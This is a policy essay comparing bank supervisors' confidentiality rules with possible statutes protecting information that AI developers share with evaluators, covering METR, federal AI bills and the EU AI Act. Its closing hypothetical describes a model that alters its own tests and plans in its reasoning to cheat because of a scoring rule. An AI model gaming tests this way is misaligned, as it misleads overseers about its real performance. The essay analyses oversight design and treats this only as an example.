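In June 2026 the FDIC proposed revising its disclosure rule for the first time in 30 years, according to a comment letter from the CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors. Banks currently need the agency's advance approval for most disclosures (Orrick, *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval*, 2026). The proposal, *Disclosure of Information*, would let banks share confidential supervisory information with affiliates and certain others for appropriate business purposes without that approval. ICBA (2026), the trade association for community banks, says the recipients would include lawyers, auditors, accountants and other service providers, and that banks could also disclose information for a planned merger or the hiring of a senior executive.

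The OCC's proposal followed in August, with comments due by 5 October. It would make CSI a separate category of non-public OCC information. Banks could share CSI without approval in six situations, if the disclosure is necessary or appropriate for effective supervision. The table compares the proposal with the Federal Reserve's current rule.

| Recipient | Federal Reserve rule in force | OCC proposal |
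|---|---|---|
| Affiliated companies | allowed for business purposes | allowed |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | allowed when their work requires it | allowed with a confidentiality agreement and a log, if incorporated in the United States |
| Consultants and other service providers | allowed with written agreements and a log | same terms as for lawyers and auditors |
| Candidate for a senior executive post | permission needed | one candidate at a time, with the board's approval |
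| Possible merger partner | permission needed | up to three, during good-faith negotiations |
| A merger partner's lawyers and consultants | permission needed | allowed if based in the United States |
| Nonprofit researcher or trade association | permission needed | allowed for anonymised, combined data or for a trade association's advocacy |

The proposal looks stricter for outside lawyers and auditors than the OCC's current rule, which doesn't require them to sign anything. Under the proposed agreement, a service provider would also have to accept the OCC's regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. A law firm might well hesitate to accept that term, and the OCC asks whether it is too burdensome.

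The confidentiality agreement is the most original part. It would have to be in writing and governed by American law, limit access to people with a business need, limit use to the stated purpose, and require the information to be returned or destroyed afterwards. Both sides would have to accept that the OCC must be told of any breach. The agreement would name the OCC as an intended beneficiary, so the agency could sue the recipient directly without having signed the agreement itself. The OCC could then stop requiring advance approval without relying entirely on the bank to enforce the agreement.

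A merger partner would also have to give up any claim against the OCC over errors in the information and agree not to mention CSI in the merger contract. If the contract could mention CSI, a buyer might insist on a better rating before completing the deal, which would pressure examiners to provide one.

The exception for nonprofits could help the public learn about supervision, as well as helping banks. A university could collect examination findings from many banks and publish patterns in them, such as regional differences in how harshly examiners treat the same fault. But banks would choose whether to take part, and those with the most embarrassing reports would have the least reason to. The OCC is also considering whether to let banks share CSI with each other, which the Federal Reserve rejected in 2020, but it worries that banks would press one another for information. Insurers aren't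 among the six exceptions, and the proposed definition of a service provider leaves out a bank's financial counterparties.

While the agencies were loosening control over what banks may share, they also promised to handle what banks send them more carefully. Banks had reason for concern because the OCC told Congress in April 2025 that intruders had accessed emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. According to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026), the agencies said in July 2026 that they would limit the sending and storage of the most sensitive material and use alternatives such as on-site review. They also promised to tell a bank about any material breach involving its CSI within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevented this.

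Banks had wanted firmer guarantees. Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that a binding rule requires a bank to report a serious breach to its regulators within 36 hours, whereas the agencies made their 72-hour promise in an unenforceable memo. A bank can't withhold its records until the agencies' security improves, because the examiners' right to see them doesn't depend on how well the government protects its copies.

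## Whether the banking rules would work for AI developers

A bank has to give its supervisor records even if it doubts that the supervisor's computers are secure, while an AI developer with the same worry can usually refuse. Lawmakers who want to model AI rules on banking rules therefore have to decide whether to copy only the secrecy rules or also the power to demand records.

The argument for copying the secrecy rules has four premises:

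1. Overseers need confidential information to judge whether a model is safe.
2. Developers share more of it when they can control where it goes next.
3. A statute controls onward disclosure better than a contract does.
4. The banking rules show how to write such a statute.

### Would secrecy bring more sharing?

The easiest premise to establish is that overseers need confidential information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic's "less than twofold" speed-up was close to two only because it had the private figures. But overseers need some kinds of information more often than others. Bank examiners spend much of their time checking how a bank manages its risks, and turn to the raw data when something looks wrong. An AI overseer that worked this way would read incident reports and test results constantly but training methods only occasionally, so it would seldom need the secrets that rivals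 want most.

It is less certain that developers would share more if a law controlled where the information went next. Such a law would probably help with a lawyer's memo about an incident, which a developer withholds mainly because an opponent in a later lawsuit might read it. But developers have already shared a lot without one. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft of its sabotage report in 2025, and later gave it internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic's stated reason for cutting most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment was that publication could help other developers, so a law against leaks would not have changed that decision.

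The law requires banks to hand over their records, so their experience also doesn't show whether a company that is free to refuse would share more if promised confidentiality.

### What a statute adds to a contract

A statute can protect confidential information in ways that a contract between a developer and an evaluator cannot. It can preserve legal privilege after an outsider has read a document. A written promise of confidentiality from federal prosecutors did not preserve it for Toberoff. A statute can also exempt a file from freedom-of-information requests, bind people who never signed an agreement, and let an agency fine someone for a leak without proving a financial loss.

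Contracts allow more public disclosure than the banking rules do. For its November assessment, METR had the right to tell the public whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A consultant who publicly discussed what a bank's examination report left out would break the supervisor's rules. If Congress applied the rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) to AI evaluators unchanged, the public would learn less than it does now.

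A law that went that far might also be unconstitutional. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not bar a grand jury witness from revealing his own testimony after the investigation ended. Courts are more willing to enforce secrecy about facts a person learned only through a confidential process. Congress could therefore probably bar an evaluator from revealing a training method, but it might have more trouble barring the evaluator from saying that a model is dangerous.

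### The case for supervision

The banking rules are an incomplete model for an AI statute because they assume a supervisor that already has the power to examine the bank. Examiners of national banks have had that power since 1864. Congress protected their reports a century later, through Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act. A statute that copied only the confidentiality rules would protect whatever information AI developers chose to share, but it would not give anyone the right to see the rest.

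Proposals for AI supervision start with the power to gather information. The fullest case is *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The post, which gives Wills's own views, defines supervision as broad powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Developers would then send regular reports, and supervisors could demand documents, observe meetings and interview staff at any level.

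At first, the supervisors might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that a company uses internally.

Wills favours this approach because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules for frontier AI, and fixed rules would soon be out of date. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that frontier AI meets the three conditions he requires for supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could, and the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion.

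The last condition is the hardest to meet. Bank supervisors have agreed measures of capital and liquidity, yet Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors still acted too slowly. AI supervisors would have no agreed measure of whether a model might undermine human control. Wills wants supervisors to have discretion because of uncertainty, so this objection doesn't defeat his case, but it does mean that they would often make judgments that outsiders couldn't check.

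Wills acknowledges other drawbacks. Supervisors may defer to companies that could pay them far more, or use their discretion arbitrarily, and developers may not know how to comply. Supervisors' access to company information also makes them a target for hackers. An agency with copies of every developer's training methods would be a more attractive target than any single evaluator, which is a good reason for supervisors to read most material on the developer's premises.

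### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) offered embedded evaluators employee-like access, citing the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He called on governments to require the same arrangement at other frontier companies.

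The daily work does look similar. The legal position is very different, as a comparison with METR's team at Anthropic shows.

| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | statute | agreement |
| Who can end the access | Congress | Anthropic |
| Size | 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff for each of the eight largest banking companies in 2014 | six people |
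| Power to order changes | yes | no |
| Publication | the agency normally keeps findings secret | METR publishes its assessments, with redactions |

Gyges quotes and rejects the comparison, writing that "something has gone badly wrong" in forming or explaining the policy if Amodei really believes that METR could check Anthropic as a government regulator checks a bank. Gyges adds that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants, which generally bar them from auditing people they have lived with or dated. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

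Gyges is right that METR can criticise Anthropic but can't order it to do anything. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement about its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, METR said it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. But METR told the public more than bank examiners did, as the last row of the table shows. Depositors learned nothing from the examiners who could order Silicon Valley Bank to change its practices, while METR published its disagreement with Anthropic within days of finishing its work on site.

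Gyges goes too far in saying that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A company trying to do that would be unlikely to ask governments to make the arrangement compulsory, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. A statutory right of access would remove the objection about revocation. It would not remove social ties between evaluators and developers, and so few people can do this work that a strict rule against such ties might disqualify many of them. A cooling-off period would be easier to apply. Federal law already bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from taking a job with a bank they examined.

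Evaluators would still depend on developers if developers chose them. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the proposal, a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and enough access. Assigning evaluators would make them more independent than any secrecy rule could, because they wouldn't need to please a developer to get their next job.

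In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits against binding standards set by the government. The coalition wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026).

### How AI differs from banking

The best argument for secrecy in banking is that a published criticism can cause a run. AI developers have no depositors to start one. If an evaluator reports that a model cheats on its tests, some customers may leave, but publishing the report does not make the cheating worse. Some AI findings are dangerous to publish because attackers could use them to get past a safeguard. That danger usually ends when the developer fixes the fault, so it justifies delaying publication of certain details, not keeping the whole report secret permanently.

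The public also has a stronger claim to see findings about AI developers than findings about banks. The government insures bank deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most depositors lose nothing if a bank fails after a secret warning. The public has no such insurance against an AI system that attacks a hospital's computers, and many of the people at risk have never used the developer's products. They can't protect themselves by choosing another company, but they can ask their representatives to act if they know about the danger.

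Under the banking rules, confidential supervisory information (CSI) belongs to the supervisor, which can decide to release it. It is less clear who should own the findings of a private evaluator of AI models. If the developer owned them, it could veto their release, and if the evaluator owned them, it could use the law to keep its own mistakes secret. It would make the most sense for a public regulator that could overrule both to own the findings, but the United States has no such regulator for AI.

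The small number of frontier AI developers would also affect how well the banking rules worked. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, so supervisors can publish common problems without identifying any bank. It has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one a finding concerned. A regulator could assign a permanent team to each developer, but might find it difficult to be strict. Supervisors close failing banks fairly often, with limited effects on the economy, whereas stopping one of the few leading AI developers would be a major political decision.

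Some overseers are outside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models, and European officials can demand information about models sold in the European Union. An American statute can't prevent a British official from answering a freedom-of-information request. The provision that preserves a bank's privilege after the bank shows a document to a foreign supervisor binds American courts but not foreign ones. An AI statute could limit this risk by protecting material sent abroad only when the other government has agreed to equivalent secrecy.

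### Inspections of audit firms

Accounting firm inspections are a closer model in one respect, because the inspector is not a government agency. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Board is a private nonprofit corporation that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. A firm must register with the Board before it can audit companies whose securities trade publicly in the United States. The Board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer.

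Each inspection report can have two parts. The public part describes faults that the inspectors found in particular audits, without naming the clients. The confidential part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system. The Board keeps these criticisms secret unless the firm fails to address them to its satisfaction within 12 months, in which case it publishes them.

The act protects inspection papers from civil discovery and freedom-of-information requests. The Board can share them with the SEC and certain other authorities without ending that protection.

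This arrangement gives firms a reason to fix problems, which permanent secrecy doesn't. Under a similar rule, supervisors' November 2021 criticism of Silicon Valley Bank's planning for withdrawals would have become public in November 2022 unless they had accepted the bank's fixes. The bank failed four months after that date. Publication might have started the run on the bank earlier, but an AI developer wouldn't face that danger.

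The audit rule has been slow in practice. In October 2011 the Board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a report it had issued in May 2008. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. The Board also decides for itself whether a firm has made enough progress, and readers can't check a decision to keep a criticism secret.

Overseers also have secrets to protect, as a leak from the Board showed. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, with help from current and former Board staff. KPMG staff then revised the papers for some of those audits. The firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer could prepare in the same way if it knew which transcripts an evaluator planned to review or which questions it would ask a model. A confidentiality law for AI should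 therefore also protect an overseer's plans from the developer, a point missing from most arguments about developers' secrets.

### What an AI version would need

A workable statute would first define the information it protects. The definition could cover non-public material that a developer gives an approved overseer for a safety assessment, the overseer's copies and notes, and passages in other documents that would reveal any of these. It should exclude the developer's own business records, as the Federal Reserve's rule does for banks. It should also exclude the overseer's conclusions, which would be the biggest difference from the banking rules.

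The statute would then list who may receive the material, excluding competitors and investors. The obvious recipients are the overseer's assigned staff, the developer's board, the regulator and the Government Accountability Office. A second approved evaluator should also be on the list, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can currently say whether the evidence removed from the November assessment supported its conclusions.

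Insurers are a harder case because, although bank supervisors exclude them from confidential information, AI developers publish far less about their incidents than banks do about their finances. An insurer could receive an overseer's full conclusions and ask the developer for the underlying facts, so it would not need the overseer's notes.

Two protections would still apply when the material passed to an approved recipient. Federal and state agencies could not release it in response to a public request, and showing a privileged document to an overseer would not waive the privilege against anyone else. Neither protection should extend to the regulator's own rules and procedures. An exemption as broad as Exemption 8 would have given the administration another reason to withhold its testing framework.

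A small nonprofit overseer could never pay for the secrets it might leak, so fining it for the value of a stolen training method would be pointless. A regulator could instead suspend its licence, bar the person responsible from similar work and fine anyone who profited, as the banking agencies did with Goldman Sachs. Congress should create a specific criminal offence for deliberate leaks, because prosecutors can no longer be sure that confidential information counts as property under the general theft law. Developers should also face penalties for marking ordinary records as protected or concealing material that an overseer has a right to see.

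Finally, an overseer would have to publish its conclusions by a fixed date, list what it asked for but did not receive, and say whether any redaction mattered. The regulator could delay publication of a passage for security reasons, for example if it described an unrepaired safeguard. As with audit firms, criticisms of the developer's controls could stay confidential while the developer fixed the problems, but for about 90 days instead of 12 months.

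None of these provisions gives an overseer a right of access. Under a purely voluntary system, a developer could choose which documents to show, keep its legal privilege over them and claim that outsiders had examined its safety. Congress could prevent this by protecting material only when the developer accepts a minimum level of access. Making access compulsory would be simpler and would give the developer a stronger claim to secrecy, because it could no longer protect its information by refusing access.

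### The federal bills

As of December 2026, Congress has three serious frontier AI bills before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who would examine developers and therefore who would hold developers' secrets.

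| Bill | Who would examine developers | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised version | independent verification organisations | no binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | independent verification organisations | developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | government evaluators working inside companies | models must meet federal standards before internal or external use |

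The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the banking rules. Its evaluators would work for the government and test models inside companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. That would answer Gyges's objection, since developers could not send the evaluators away. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem.

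Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' powers but not their secrecy terms, and which terms matter depends largely on who does the examining. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Trade Secrets Act would already bind the government evaluators, but any document they copied into their files would become an agency record. The most urgent need there is protection from public requests and from loss of privilege. Under the MONITOR Act, a private verifier's files would normally be closed to public requests until a copy reached the Commerce Department. Penalties for leaks would matter more, because the Trade Secrets Act would not normally bind the verifier's staff.

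The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced before Trahan revised it, has detailed confidentiality terms. Licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The regulator would have to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding, the secure submission of their reports, and the protection of trade secrets.

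The bill also anticipates redactions and requires developers to justify them. The regulator must protect trade secrets, but setting standards for those justifications is optional. These priorities should be reversed, because existing law already protects trade secrets, while developers' redactions get little outside scrutiny. State attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports through a secure channel.

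PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says the July bill would exempt material that verifiers and developers send to the regulator from Freedom of Information Act requests, and would let developers leave sensitive passages out of public versions while giving the regulator the full text. The bill therefore contains much of what an AI version of CSI would need: a category of protected information, a list of recipients and protection from public records requests.

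*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the act's heaviest penalties, which are fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying the government's emergency orders. These fines would deter a developer from running a forbidden model, but they would not deter an evaluator from leaking a file.

The July bill has a rule that banking lacks. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. Bank supervisors rely on secrecy to make examiners candid, whereas this rule would give verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in order to keep their licences. They would also have good reason to refuse an assessment if the developer withheld important evidence. However, nervous verifiers might report every conceivable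 weakness, making the serious ones harder to notice.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act already requires the European Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. The exceptions in the trade secrets directive still apply, including the one for revealing wrongdoing. Other parts of the Act extend these duties to information that developers of general-purpose models submit, and let the Commission evaluate such models itself or through experts it appoints.

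Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk or use their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. A developer would prefer these limits to the American banking rules, which let examiners look at everything and keep what they take. But an official investigating an unfamiliar danger may not know in advance which records are necessary. Prompt deletion would also make it difficult to review later whether the authority had missed a warning, as the Federal Reserve's review did after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

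Article 78 deals with foreign overseers better than American proposals tend to. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article also preserves the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings, so an official who learns that a model is dangerous can't cite confidentiality as a reason not to warn others.

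Article 78 doesn't require anyone to publish conclusions, though, and it has no rule on legal privilege. A developer that showed its lawyers' assessment to European officials would get no assurance from the article that an American court would still treat the document as privileged. It also leaves penalties for leaks to other European and national law.

### The sample file

Suppose Congress passed a statute with the five elements above and a right of access. The sample file would then go to these readers:

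| Item | Who could examine it | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|
| (a) unreleased weights | an evaluator or government tester, by running the model on the developer's servers | how often the model still alters its tests |
| (b) training method | the evaluator or auditor investigating the cause, and the regulator if it asked | that a scoring rule caused the cheating, but not the rule itself |
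| (c) reasoning transcripts | the evaluator, with the customer's identity hidden where possible | how many transcripts show the model planning to cheat |
| (d) incident report | evaluator, auditor and regulator; a foreign institute under an agreement on secrecy | what happened, what the company changed and whether the repair worked |

The statute would make the least difference for the weights, because a controlled interface already solves most of the problem of giving evaluators access to them. For the training method, the main benefit would be that a second approved evaluator could read the same description as the first. If the developer said that its scoring rule had nothing to do with the cheating and the first evaluator disagreed, the second could publish its own conclusion.

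The law would need a clause that lets developers show customers' transcripts to approved overseers despite confidentiality terms in their contracts. An American bank's customer similarly can't keep a loan file from an examiner by asking the bank for secrecy. Customers would lose some control over their data, so the clause should forbid any use of it outside the assessment and require the overseer to tell them about a leak.

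The banking rules would help most with the incident report. An auditor could read both the engineers' account and the lawyers' opinion on whether the customer might win damages, and the opinion would stay privileged. The customer could still demand the engineers' account from the developer in court. The insurer would get the auditor's conclusions, but the developer would still have to disclose the incident to the insurer before buying cover.

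If the auditor found that the repair had failed, the developer would have 90 days to produce a better one before that criticism became public. Rivals would then learn that the model had a fault, which they can't learn today, but they still wouldn't know which scoring rule to avoid.
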